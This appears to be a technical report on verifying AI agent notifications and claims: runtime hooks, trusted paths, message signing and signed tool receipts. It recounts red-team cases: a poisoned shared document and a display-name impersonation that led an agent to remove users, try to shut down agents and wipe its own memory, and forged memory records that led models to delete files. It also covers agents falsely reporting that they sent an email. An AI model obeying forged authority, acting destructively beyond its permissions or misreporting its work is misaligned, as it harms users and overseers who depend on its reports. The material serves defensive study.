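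The developer's wording can also make a runtime notification misleading. The notice "send_email ran; the mail service accepted the message for sending" reports only what the runtime recorded. If the developer had written "The supplier has been informed" into the program, the notice would overstate every result, as the model's final answer did in the original transcript. The program repeats this wording on every run, so a developer who finds the error can correct it for all later runs.

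### Runtime events with the model's words inside

The runtime can reliably send a notification whose content is unreliable. Claude Code's Stop event fires when the agent finishes responding, and one of its fields contains the model's final answer. If a developer forwards that field to the user's phone, a claim such as "I sent the email" arrives as a runtime notification but is no more reliable than it was in the chat.

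An event's name can also mislead. Claude Code's TaskCompleted event records a declaration, though its name suggests a finding that the work is done. According to Anthropic, it fires when an agent marks a task as completed, or when an agent working in a team ends its turn with tasks still in progress. Anthropic's example adds a real check with a hook that runs the project's software tests and blocks the task from closing if they fail. For a task called "inform the supplier", a similar hook could keep the task open until the runtime's record contains a successful call to send_email.

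Developers can also set up a Claude Code hook to send an event to a language model for judgment, or to start a second agent to examine it, instead of running ordinary code. A notice based on that judgment would again depend on a model, although not the one that did the work.

### Gaps in runtime notices

If the developer notifies the user only on PostToolUse, the user gets no notification when the email tool fails. Claude Code has a separate event for a tool that started and then failed. Neither event fires if the runtime rejects the call before execution, for example because the address is missing or the user denied permission. PostToolUse can also fire when the email wasn't sent. If a send_email function returns "refused" as ordinary text without flagging an error, the runtime treats the call as successful and triggers the event.

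The hook may not finish. Anthropic notes that pressing Esc cancels PostToolUse hooks at once, and by then the email may already have gone out. If the file path is mistyped, the hook never runs, and on most events Claude Code continues anyway. For hooks that run before a tool, developers can make a failed hook block the call instead. A developer who wants no unrecorded emails could therefore write one entry before each call and another with the outcome. If an entry had no outcome, someone would need to check whether the email was sent.

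Notices from a tool's side can be sparser still. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer tools and data. It defines a notification as a one-way message to which the receiver must not respond, so the sender gets no confirmation that anyone received it. During a long operation, such as emailing 100 suppliers, a server can send progress notifications like this:

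1. The application attaches a token to its request, and the server repeats the token in each notification to show which operation it concerns.
2. The server reports a number, such as 50 out of 100. The number must rise with each notification.
3. The server can add a sentence for people to read.

The Model Context Protocol requires the progress token to belong to an operation in progress, which ties each notification to a request that the application made. But the server may send notifications as often as it likes or not at all. The message is free text, and the documentation's example is "Reticulating splines...", a joke loading message from the SimCity games. A user who sees 50 out of 100 is relying on the server's count. If no notifications appear, the user can't tell whether the server has stalled or just doesn't report progress.

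MCP also has notifications for log messages, but Model Context Protocol's *Logging* marks them as deprecated since the revision of 28 July 2026. Under that revision, a request that doesn't specify a level of detail produces no log notifications. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* says nothing in the protocol replaces them, so developers have to collect logs by other means. An application that needs to know how an operation ended should rely on the response to its request and treat notifications as extras.

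### OpenClaw's scheduled check-ins

In OpenClaw's check-ins, called heartbeats, the runtime prompts the model on a schedule, and the model decides whether to alert the user. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models. Each time, the runtime sends the model a fixed prompt, along with a short private checklist if the user has set one up. The prompt includes an instruction to reply NO_REPLY if nothing needs attention, and the runtime suppresses that reply. If something needs attention, the model writes an alert and the runtime delivers it.

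The model can also answer by calling a tool, heartbeat_respond, with the alert's text and a notify field set to true or false. OpenClaw gives the tool call precedence over any text reply. The runtime gets an unambiguous decision to act on, but the model still makes that decision.

Suppose the checklist includes "see whether the supplier has replied about 14 May", and the user has heard nothing by noon. The user can't tell from the silence whether the supplier hasn't replied, the model overlooked the reply or judged it unimportant, or no check-in took place. OpenClaw skips check-ins outside the hours the user has set, when the agent is busy with other work, and when it has no address for the alert.

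Shapira and colleagues ran into this problem with an earlier version. They found the check-ins and OpenClaw's other scheduled jobs buggy. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people had to notice the failures and restart jobs or trigger check-ins by hand. An upgrade on 10 February 2026, during the study, partly fixed this.

The agents in that study used a different code word, HEARTBEAT_OK, which OpenClaw still accepts from older custom prompts. If the word is at the start or end of a reply and the rest is no longer than 300 characters, the runtime drops the whole reply. If a model broke the instruction to leave the code word out of alerts and wrote "The supplier has not confirmed 14 May. HEARTBEAT_OK", the runtime would drop the warning and the user would never receive it, even though it was correct.

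The model can also affect later check-ins by replacing the checklist when it calls heartbeat_respond. If its new version omits the supplier, the check-in prompt will contain no reminder to check the supplier. The default prompt also includes an instruction not to infer old tasks from earlier conversations.

Users can remove some of the ambiguity about whether a check-in happened. One setting makes OpenClaw pass on an acknowledgment when the model reports that all is well, and the status command shows the most recent check-in event. If a check-in was skipped, the runtime gives a reason, such as "no-route" when there is nowhere to send the alert. But the acknowledgment is also model text, so it doesn't prove that the model checked properly. The user would need the record of tool calls from the check-in to see whether the agent even opened the inbox.

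### The reference monitor and the trusted path

Computer security researchers worked on a related problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some might write hostile programs. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is authorised to do. Anderson required any implementation to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

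Anderson's mechanism decides whether an action may proceed, while a notification only reports one. The requirements still carry over well, because a notice can appear every time only if the component that emits it sees every action. A notify_user tool fails the requirement of constant invocation, since the model chooses when to call it. Hooks come closer to meeting the requirements. Claude Code runs them automatically, and a company's administrators can set up hooks that user and project settings can't disable, which partly meets the requirement of tamper-proofing. The requirement that the mechanism be small enough to test fully is harder to meet. Nobody can fully test a hook that asks a language model for a verdict, and Anthropic calls even the code that filters commands by pattern "best-effort". Anthropic directs developers who need a firm allow-or-deny rule to Claude Code's permission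 system.

On a shared computer, a hostile program could draw a perfect copy of the login screen and collect passwords. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, therefore required the more secure classes of system to provide a trusted path, which is a way for a person at a terminal to communicate directly with the part of the system that enforces security, called the trusted computing base. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate the path, and untrusted software can't imitate it. In the stricter classes, the path must also be unmistakably distinguishable from all others. Windows later provided a trusted path by asking people to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in, because ordinary programs could not intercept that combination.

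In an AI agent, the model's output corresponds to the untrusted software, because its text may be wrong even if the model isn't hostile. If an agent shows runtime notices and the model's answers in the same chat window, and only the wording distinguishes them, the user has no trusted path to the runtime.

Together, the two ideas cover two rows of the comparison table: whether the notice appears every time and whether anything else can imitate it. They don't ensure that the notice's content is true. A tamper-proof component with its own protected display could still show an email addressed to the wrong supplier, because it copies the address from the model's call.

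### What the runtime cannot see

Some of the most useful information about a task exists only in the model's processing, if anywhere. Suppose the user's address book lists two contacts at the supplier, and the model picks one without being sure. The runtime records a valid address, a successful call and an acceptance by the mail service, but not that the choice was close to a guess. Only the model could raise the doubt, either in its answer or through a tool such as Claude Code's AskUserQuestion, which asks the user multiple-choice questions.

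So runtime notices shouldn't replace the model's messages altogether. An unverified expression of doubt is also less risky than an unverified claim of success. If the model writes "I wasn't sure which address to use", the user will probably check the address, and a false alarm wastes only a minute. A user who believes a false "I sent the email" checks nothing, and the supplier may hold the goods for the wrong day. The model may still fail to mention its doubt, so its messages can't guarantee a warning. A sensible notice would include the facts from the runtime's record and any comment from the model, clearly marked as the model's own words.

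For some actions, the developer can have the runtime ask the user for approval every time, instead of relying on the model to be unsure. For example, the user would see the address before any email goes out. That works for a few emails a day, but it would soon become tiresome with an agent that sends hundreds.

### Too many notices

An agent may run hundreds of tools in an afternoon, and a user who gets a notice for each will stop reading them, including the one about the supplier email. This is a serious objection to notifying on every event, and the documented designs all make some concession to it. Anthropic times several of Claude Code's desktop notifications to reach people who seem to have left the terminal. A permission request normally triggers one only if the user hasn't typed for about six seconds, and the notice that the agent is waiting for a new instruction comes after about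 60 seconds. OpenClaw suppresses the quiet check-ins, and MCP recommends limiting the rate of progress notifications.

The objection is weaker against recording every event, since a record doesn't interrupt anyone. A runtime can store all events and alert the user to a few. If the model selects those few, the user must again trust it to mention what matters. OpenClaw has this weakness with some background commands. Its runtime detects that a command has finished and starts a turn for the model, but the model stays silent if it judges the result not worth reporting. A fixed rule in code avoids this problem. For the user in the example, the rule could send an immediate notice for every email to an outside address and a daily count for everything else. A fixed rule will sometimes pick dull events and miss interesting ones, but the user can know in advance what it covers.

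### Actions that bypass the tool

A notice attached to send_email covers only emails that the agent sends with that tool. Many agents can also run general-purpose code, which can do much of what the specialised tools do. Anthropic describes the equivalent gap for files. A hook on Claude Code's file-editing tools doesn't run when a shell command, or a program outside Claude Code, rewrites the same file. Developers can close this gap for particular files with a different hook, FileChanged, which watches the file on disk and runs no matter what changed it.

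Gaps can also arise by accident. On Windows machines without Git Bash, Claude Code runs shell commands through its PowerShell tool instead of its Bash tool. A hook written only for the Bash tool never fires there, even though the agent is still running shell commands.

The absence of a notice is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, unless the notice comes from a point that every route has to pass. This is Anderson's requirement of constant invocation again, and meeting it often means moving the check away from the tool and closer to the effect. For files, that point is the disk. For email, the developer could allow messages to leave only through the company's mail account and block other network routes. The account's log would then list every email, however the agent produced it. Such a log usually contains less information about the task. It would show that a message went to the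 supplier at a certain time, but not which user's request or tool call led to it, so the developer would also need the runtime's events to link the email to its origin.

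## How a recipient can tell runtime messages from model text

A runtime notice is useful only if the reader can tell that it came from the runtime. In the supplier example, the user reads a screen, the model reads a stream of text and the supplier reads an email, so a check that works for one may be useless to the others.

### The user's screen

A chat window might mark runtime notices with a tick, a grey box and the word "System". The model can write the tick and the word itself. If the app turns the model's formatting codes into headings and boxes, the model can also produce something close to the grey box. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because language models tend to continue patterns. A model whose input contains twenty genuine notices may write another for an email that was never sent. A more elaborate label helps only if the app stops the model's text from reproducing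 it, and the user can't see whether it does.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a system for signing email that the supplier's mail software probably uses, addresses a similar problem. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011) explain in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* that the signature goes in a message's header so that signature-related text in the body doesn't confuse readers or mail programs. A chat app can make the same separation on screen by showing runtime notices in an activity panel beside the conversation, much as a web browser keeps its address bar outside the area where a page can draw.

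The panel gives the user a trusted path, as defined in the previous section, as long as only the runtime can write to it. An agent with broad access to the user's computer could break that condition by opening a window or triggering a desktop notification. A separate channel, such as text messages from the runtime, has the same weakness if messages from the notify_user tool arrive under the same sender name, because the user again has only the wording to tell them apart.

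If a notice cites an event identifier such as call-71, the user can open the runtime's record of that event and compare the two. The identifier alone doesn't show that the runtime wrote the notice, because it appears in the model's input and the model can repeat it. The user has to open the record from the app's own menu, since a link in the chat could lead to a different page. The record has to show the recipient's address and the email's text, or a false claim about an email to the supplier could cite a real email to somebody else.

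Even a well-protected panel displays some of the model's words, because the runtime copies the address and the body from the tool call. If the panel prints the body without a border, a line in the email that happens to look like a status field will pass for one. Copied text therefore needs its own marking inside the notice. Here is a bad notice for the supplier email, which appears in the chat:

> ✅ System: Email sent. The supplier has been informed that the delivery has moved to 14 May.

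A better one appears in the activity panel:

> send_email ran at 10:42. Event call-71 (open record)
>
> Address chosen by the model: orders@supplier.example
>
> Text written by the model: "Please note that the delivery has moved to 14 May."
>
> Response from the mail service: "Accepted for sending, message M-2291"

The model could have written every word of the bad notice, which also overstates what the runtime has confirmed. The better notice shows the user who supplied each part. She might notice a wrong address, for example, and would know that the runtime had only copied it. The better notice is longer, so on a phone the app could show only the first line and the mail service's response until the user taps the notice.

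### The model's input

The model has no activity panel. Leong (2026) points out in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the agent's stored memory and the tool results all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. The runtime can separate these sources with markers, but a claim of authority inside a web page or stored note is just text controlled by whoever wrote the page or note.

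In OpenClaw, text the model wrote earlier can come back to it as a standing instruction. According to Shapira and colleagues, the framework inserts the agent's instruction files into the model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit those files. One of their agents also mistook its own earlier posts in a shared Discord channel for the work of a second copy of itself, and began posting source code to compare with the supposed copy.

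Leong, an independent researcher, published the paper in August 2026 and corrected it heavily in October. It is about self-arbitration, in which the model itself settles a conflict between instructions. In the main experiment, a simulated file assistant has two conflicting stored records. One is an instruction to preserve a directory, and the other is a forged deletion order written in the style of an official notice. With one fixed wording, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Without the claim of authority, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively.

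Other wordings worked far less often. Leong tried 50 of them on 29 endpoints (the names under which a service offers its models) and reports three averages for the same trials. Under the scoring rule Leong fixed in advance, 1.21% of trials ended in a call to delete the protected directory by name. Counting calls to delete a parent directory as well gives 12.9%, and counting every deletion call gives 20.2%. The second rule calls for caution because Leong chose it after seeing the data, but it seems the most relevant to someone with files at stake, since deleting a parent directory would normally remove everything inside it.

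A deletion doesn't show that the forged authority persuaded the model, because in a related test all ten endpoints also deleted files in many trials after a casual request from a colleague who claimed no authority. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of claiming authority. The system prompt allowed the assistant only to read files, the user asked for a deletion, and Leong varied the stored record. When the record included a claim that the assistant's permissions had temporarily been raised, the assistant made a deletion call in 53 of 150 trials, 50 of them with GPT-4.1-mini. When the record included only a practical reason for the deletion, the assistant made no deletion calls.

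Telling the model to examine the record first is an unreliable remedy. GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 6 of 150 trials with one version of that instruction and in all 150 with another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted nothing in this test, but it also voiced suspicion of a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials, so its suspicion was poor evidence that a record was forged.

The August version had claimed that GPT-4.1-mini detected the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files anyway in 99.3%. The first figure came from a keyword search, which also matched sentences saying that there was *no* sign of a fabricated claim. Leong repeated the test with two other language models as judges. None of the 150 responses led both judges to conclude that GPT-4.1-mini had treated the claim as fabricated.

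### Checks before the model reads a message

Since the model can't establish where a piece of text came from, ordinary code has to do it first. Leong built a check with two stages:

1. **Admission.** Every legitimate record carries a MAC, computed with a key that the model doesn't hold. A program outside the model verifies the code, the record's age and its nonce, a random value that the program accepts only once. It drops any record that fails, so the model never reads it.
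2. **Execution.** For an approved task, the runtime issues a token that permits deletions in one directory. The model never sees the token. When the model requests a deletion, the runtime checks whether the requested path lies inside that directory.

Leong tested the check in 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on an isolated set of real files.

| Situation | Trials | Result |
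|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned record | 750 | All rejected at admission |
| Validly signed record asks for a deletion; no token | 150 | No deletion |
| Validly signed record asks for a deletion outside the token's directory | 108 | No deletion |
| Validly signed record asks for a deletion inside the token's directory | 42 | Deletion in 31 |
| Owner-approved deletion | 150 | Deletion in 120 |
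| Ordinary request to list or archive files | 150 | At least one tool call in 146 |

The 750 rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because they happened before any model ran, and a correct program that compares two codes will always reject a wrong one. Leong describes the trials as a test of whether the program works, not of how well it would withstand a determined attacker. Separate testing found a bug that let through a record dated ten minutes in the future. Most of the 30 approved deletions that didn't happen failed because the test setup cut off Claude's answers. With a higher output limit, 144 of 150 succeeded.

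The check couldn't stop the 31 unwanted deletions. A trusted program had signed a record that contained somebody else's instruction, and the target was inside the permitted directory, so the record passed both stages. The supplier's reply could cause the same problem if the agent read it through an inbox tool and it contained a sentence styled as a system notice cancelling the order. The tool result would be genuine, but authenticating it would confirm only that the inbox returned the text, not that the text's author had any authority over the order.

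Shapira and colleagues recorded an attack of this kind on Ash, the agent that had claimed to delete a secret email. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions, presented as holidays with special rules. Ash then tried to shut down other agents, removed users from the server and, without prompting, sent the link to another agent. Checking who wrote the memory file would not have caught the attack, because Ash had saved the link itself, but checking the document against a stored hash would have revealed the edits.

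The check also has to cover every route into the model's input. If developers sign only memory records, a forged tool result still reaches the model. In a simulation with 37 models, Leong replaced unsigned content with a notice that verification had failed. After this removed the forged memory records and tool results, none of 10,245 responses called the deletion tool.

Leong says not to rely on several older totals in the paper, because no log of the individual trials has been found. They include the rate at which models obeyed forged tool results, the comparison figures for models without the memory check, and an early comparison of warning prompts. Leong also discounts all of an earlier study of conflicts between memory and instructions, because the surviving logs don't reproduce its reported 124,325 trials. The sandbox results do have logs, and a language-model auditor recomputed them.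 But Leong has released no code or data with the October version, and no other person has replicated the work.

### A display name taken for an identity

An agent also has to know who is talking to it. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID, which Discord keeps constant when a display name changes, was not the owner's, and refused again.

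The researcher then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. The model's input there did not include the earlier conversation or Ash's suspicions. Ash inferred that the researcher was its owner, mainly from the display name and the tone, and did not check further. It began preparing to shut itself down. On the researcher's instructions, it also wiped the files containing its memory, tool settings and character, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

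The user ID would have exposed the impostor in the second channel too, but nothing made Ash check it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, but note that other platforms may not have a stable identifier. It would be safer for the runtime to compare IDs in code and block privileged requests from anyone but the owner, since a model that compared IDs in one channel and not in the next can't be relied on to do so every time.

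*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't depend on Discord:

1. Each user has a secret key. It produces a MAC over the user's identifier, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time.
2. A gateway outside the agent verifies the code. By default it accepts only messages from within a 300-second window, and it rejects any nonce that it has already seen.
3. The first valid message ties the session to that user, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in the session.
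4. Every tool call has to cite the identifier of the user's current message.

A stranger could still write "Chris approved this", but the sentence would carry no authority. *aiAuthZ* claims that this defeats both the impersonation and the constitution attack. The claim seems sound for impersonation, as long as the owner's key stays secret. It is more doubtful for the constitution attack, because Ash might read the altered document while working on a genuine request from its owner, and its tool calls would then cite a valid message.

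Agents can also go wrong when they try to verify an identity themselves. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, two agents correctly judged an email to be fraudulent, but their method was circular. The sender claimed that a Discord account had been compromised, and the agents relied on that same account to confirm that it hadn't been, which would have been worthless as evidence if the claim were true.

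### What an email signature tells the supplier

The supplier sees neither the activity panel nor the runtime's records, only an email that appears to come from a customer. If the customer's company uses DKIM, the supplier's mail system can check the email as follows:

1. Before the email leaves the company, the company's mail system computes a hash of some or all of the message and signs it with the private key for the company's domain, such as customer.example.
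2. The mail system puts the signature and the domain's name in the header.
3. The supplier's mail system looks up the public key in the domain's own records in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and verifies the signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's key signed the email and that the signed content hasn't changed since. According to Crocker and colleagues, the domain thereby claims "some responsibility" for the message. They deliberately separate the signer from the apparent author, and the signing domain doesn't even have to match the sender's address that the supplier sees. (A later standard, DMARC, lets receiving systems check for that match.)

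None of this shows whether a person or an agent wrote the email. The agent's send_email tool and an employee can use the same company account, and the mail system signs both messages the same way. An intruder who had taken over the account would get a valid signature too. The signature also doesn't show whether the delivery has really moved to 14 May. If the date looks odd, the supplier would learn more by phoning the customer on a number already on file. The same uncertainty about who wrote a message would matter more with a false tip to the police, which a later section covers.

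The company could also identify emails from its AI agent by using DKIM's optional field for the "agent or user" on whose behalf the domain signs (the phrase predates today's AI agents). It could reserve one value of this field for the agent. But the standard doesn't define what these values mean beyond the domain name, so the supplier would have to know the company's convention. An email without the agent's value might still contain text the agent wrote, if an employee had pasted it in.

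### Signed identities for agents

If the supplier also uses an agent, the customer's agent might contact it directly instead of using email. The supplier's agent would then need to know whose agent it was dealing with. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available standards, explains why a login designed for people doesn't transfer well to agents. Whether a person logs in with a fingerprint, a device or a password, the login is tied to one body that nobody can copy, and software has nothing equivalent.

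The most developed proposal, described in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, is an open standard that lets agents from different makers work together without access to each other's internals. Each agent can publish an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, its skills and how callers must authenticate. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 of A2A also requires an authorisation check on every operation, so a caller can see and cancel only the tasks it has access to.

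Publishers can sign their cards but don't have to. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the verifying program first puts the card's fields into a standard order and spacing, so that cards with the same content produce identical data. It then fetches the publisher's public key and checks the signature. The supplier would still need a list of publishers it trusts, because a stranger's signature can be as valid as a known customer's.

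A signed card confirms who made a claim about an agent, but it doesn't confirm that the claim is true. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) notes that these cards were designed for finding agents and routing work to them, and that an agent can declare one capability and execute another. Red Hat's test program, AgentTrust, sends an agent sample requests and compares its answers with the record of the tools it ran. One pattern the program looks for is an agent that politely declines a request outside its declared role when the record shows it had already run tools missing from its card.

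Other proposals sign the messages themselves. One is ATTP, a draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft's file name marks it as an individual's submission, so it doesn't have the standing of DKIM. ATTP covers traffic between agents and web servers. Each request must carry a credential called an Agent Passport and a signature over its content, along with a nonce and the time. The server checks these before any application code runs, and it must sign its responses too.

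*Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) is closer to email. An organisation's server vouches for its agents' messages under the organisation's domain name, and the receiving server stores messages for agents that are offline. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with messages that pass through several agents. It puts the content in a signed envelope so that the last recipient can detect changes. If the customer's agent wrote "14 May" and a logistics agent forwarded the envelope, the supplier's agent could check that the date hadn't been changed. If the logistics agent wrote its own summary instead, the original signature wouldn't cover it.

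With any of these schemes, code has to verify the signature before the message enters the receiving model's input, for the same reason that it has to verify a memory record. If the customer's runtime signs whatever its model writes, the signature shows where "I sent the email" came from, but the statement is still only the model's claim. The signed message would need to keep the runtime's own fields separate from the model's words, as the user's activity panel does. *AgentDID* (2026), another proposal for agent identity, verifies identity and state separately because a receiver can't assume an agent's report about its own runtime state is true.

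## Signed receipts that tie a claim to an executed tool call

The runtime creates a signed receipt when it executes a tool call, so the signature covers the call itself rather than a message the model wrote. A program can then check a claim such as "I sent the email" against the receipts before the user sees the claim. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, March 2026) proposes such a scheme and tests how many false claims it catches.

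### Making and checking a receipt

In Basu's system, NabaOS, the supplier email would go through these steps:

1. The model requests send_email, and the runtime executes the call.
2. The runtime computes one hash of the input (the address and the body) and another of the mail service's response.
3. Code written for that particular tool extracts the main facts from the response, such as the message number.
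4. The runtime puts the hashes and facts into a record, adds a MAC computed with a secret key, and stores the result as a receipt.
5. The runtime gives the model the response and the receipt's identifier, but not the key or the full receipt. It also instructs the model to label every factual claim in its answer with the kind of evidence behind it and the identifier of the receipt it relies on.
6. A verification program looks up each receipt that the model cites, recomputes the MAC and compares the claim with the receipt's contents.
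7. The user sees the answer with a trust level, from "Fully Verified" down to "Ungrounded". For riskier work, the developer can have the program block an answer that contradicts the receipts.

The receipt for the supplier email would look like this, with invented values. The last column shows which fields go into the MAC, according to Basu's printed formula.

| Field | Value | In the MAC |
|---|---|---|
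| id | r-58 | Yes |
| tool_name | send_email | Yes |
| input_hash | SHA-256 of the address and the body | Yes |
| output_hash | SHA-256 of "Accepted for sending, message M-2291" | Yes |
| result_count | 1 | No |
| facts | status: accepted for sending; message: M-2291 | No |
| timestamp_ms | 10:42, in milliseconds | Yes |
| duration_ms | 640 | No |
| signature | HMAC-SHA256 of the fields marked "Yes" | |

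HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code (MAC) from a hash function. Basu calls the result a signature, but HMAC uses one secret key and no public key.

If the model never requests send_email but writes "I sent the email" and cites receipt r-59, the program searches the session's receipts for r-59, finds nothing and flags a fabricated tool call. The model couldn't forge a valid receipt either, because it lacks the MAC key.

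The check is weaker if the model cites a real receipt for something else, such as r-57 for looking up the supplier's address. The program finds r-57 and its MAC is valid, so to catch the error it would have to compare the receipt's tool with the one in the claim. Basu doesn't list that comparison among the steps for claims about tool output, so a developer should add it.

The receipt works better for searches, Basu's main examples, than for actions. The facts worth checking about an inbox search are in the tool's output, but those about a sent email are mostly in the input. The mail service's response doesn't include 14 May, so the facts field doesn't either, and the receipt holds only a hash of the email's body. To check a claim about the date, the program would need its own copy of the body, which it could verify against input_hash before reading the date.

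The labels come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the sources of knowledge. They separate direct tool output from other categories, such as inference, outside sources and claims that nothing was found. In the original run, "I sent the email" would count as tool output, and "The supplier now has the new delivery date" as an inference. For an inference, the program checks only that the facts behind it exist. The user would see that the agent had inferred that the supplier has the new date, which is more useful than a pass or fail.

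The paper's title contrasts receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Applied to a language model, such a proof can show that a particular model computed a particular answer. This would help a customer who pays for an expensive model and suspects the provider of substituting a cheaper one. But if the model wrote "I sent the email" without calling the tool, the proof would still be valid, because the model did compute that sentence, even though no email was sent. Basu reports that one such system takes minutes per query and that another is thousands of times slower than running the model normally, whereas checking receipts takes less than 15 milliseconds. A developer could in principle use both.

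### Basu's test

Basu's benchmark has 1,800 scenarios, each with a user's request, the output of simulated tools and an agent's answer. In 600 of them, the answer is clean. For the other 1,200, Basu inserted errors into correct answers, with 200 scenarios for each of six kinds of error. The scenarios are divided equally among English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
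| Reference to a tool call that never ran | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Overall, the system detected 91% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean answers. It added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative, a small classifier that looks for warning signs in the text, detected 68%, with 10% false alarms. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging differences detected 45%, with 12% false alarms and a delay of several seconds. The comparison somewhat favours receipts, because most of the inserted errors contradict the tool record, which the receipt system reads.

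### How many flags would be right

The share of flags that are correct depends on how often agents make false reports in the first place. Suppose that 1 report in 100 is false and that every false report claims a call that never ran, so that the 94.2% rate applies. For 10,000 reports, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 94 | 6 | 100 |
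| True reports | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| Total | 490 | 9,510 | 10,000 |

Of the 490 flags, 94 (about 19%) are correct. The other 396 are on emails that were actually sent. A user who checks a few of these and finds nothing wrong may soon ignore the flags.

Even catching all 100 false reports would hardly change this, since only about 20% of flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms from 4% to 1% would raise the figure to nearly half. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on about 24 flagged answers out of 600. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2.7%, which would make 26% of flags correct, or as high as 5.9%, which would make 14% correct.

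The flags are more useful when the agent makes false reports more often. If 1 report in 10 were false, 72% of flags would be correct. Even at 1 in 100, the check makes unflagged reports more reliable, since only about 6 in 10,000 of them would be false. When a report is flagged, the runtime could first search its own records for a matching send_email call and alert the user only if it found none.

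The calculation may be too pessimistic for the supplier email, because the 4% covers false alarms from every kind of check, including the less certain checks on inferences. A program that only looked up receipt identifiers should raise very few false alarms, but Basu doesn't give a separate figure.

### Doubts about the results

Basu inserted the benchmark's errors deliberately, so they may not resemble the mistakes agents make in use, as the paper acknowledges. This problem is most serious for fabricated calls. Basu created these by adding references to call identifiers that didn't exist, but a model that simply writes "I sent the email" supplies no identifier to look up. The 94.2% therefore measures how well the system detects a nonexistent identifier, which is easier than detecting a false sentence.

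Even on that task, the result is lower than it should be. Basu calls the detection of fabricated calls deterministic, meaning that the same lookup always gives the same answer. An identifier is either in the session's receipts or it isn't, so a lookup should catch every missing one, but the system missed almost 6% and the paper doesn't explain why. Basu gives a partial explanation for wrong counts. Chinese groups large numbers in units of ten thousand, and the program sometimes misread them. The program has to extract one number from prose before comparing it with the other, so it can make mistakes even if the comparison itself may be deterministic.

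Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The six kinds of error have equal numbers of scenarios, so the overall detection rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87.2% rather than the reported 91%. Also, 94.2% of 200 scenarios is 188.4, which isn't a whole number. Averaging over several models or runs could produce such a fraction, but Basu doesn't describe any averaging, and it wouldn't explain the gap between 87.2% and 91%. Basu says the benchmark and code are open source but withholds their address in the paper. Using 87.2% makes little difference to the calculation above, since 18% of flags would then be correct, but the inconsistencies are a reason not to quote the detection rates as precise.

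The receipt also has a gap, because the printed formula for its MAC leaves out the result count, the facts and the duration. Basu says that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but under that formula it wouldn't. Someone with access to the stored receipts could also change M-2291 to another message number in the facts field, and the MAC would still match. The output hash gives indirect protection, because a program that still has the response can verify it against the hash and extract the count and the facts again. But the check that Basu describes reads them straight from the receipt. Including every field in the MAC would close the gap, and Basu's code may already do so. The gap matters most for later audits, because the model isn't supposed to have access to the stored receipts during the conversation.

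### Matching a sentence to a receipt

NabaOS relies on the model to connect its sentences to receipts. Basu reports that Claude followed the labelling instruction about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. If the labels are missing, the system treats the whole answer as ungrounded. This is cautious, but "Ungrounded" is a weak warning because 71.2% of the claims at that level in the benchmark were correct. A user who saw it on the claim "I sent the email" could reasonably ignore it.

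Alternatively, a program could recognise the claim itself, for example by searching for the word "sent" and requiring a receipt for send_email. That rule would miss "The supplier is up to date" and "All taken care of". It would also flag "I haven't sent the email yet", which is true and needs no receipt. Gurram and Kaynar and colleagues tested monitors that compared answers with tool results, and these also had trouble with free prose.

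Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, separate two questions: whether a receipt belongs to a particular claim, and whether its evidence supports that claim. To let code answer the first, their receipt ties the claim's exact wording and its position in the answer to the evidence, the version of the source and the ordered record of the run. Their program detected 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap in a part from elsewhere, for instance by attaching a receipt to a different claim or taking it from another run. The extra binding is necessary, because a system that just kept a citation and a log side by side detected only 18% of the attempts to move a receipt to another claim.

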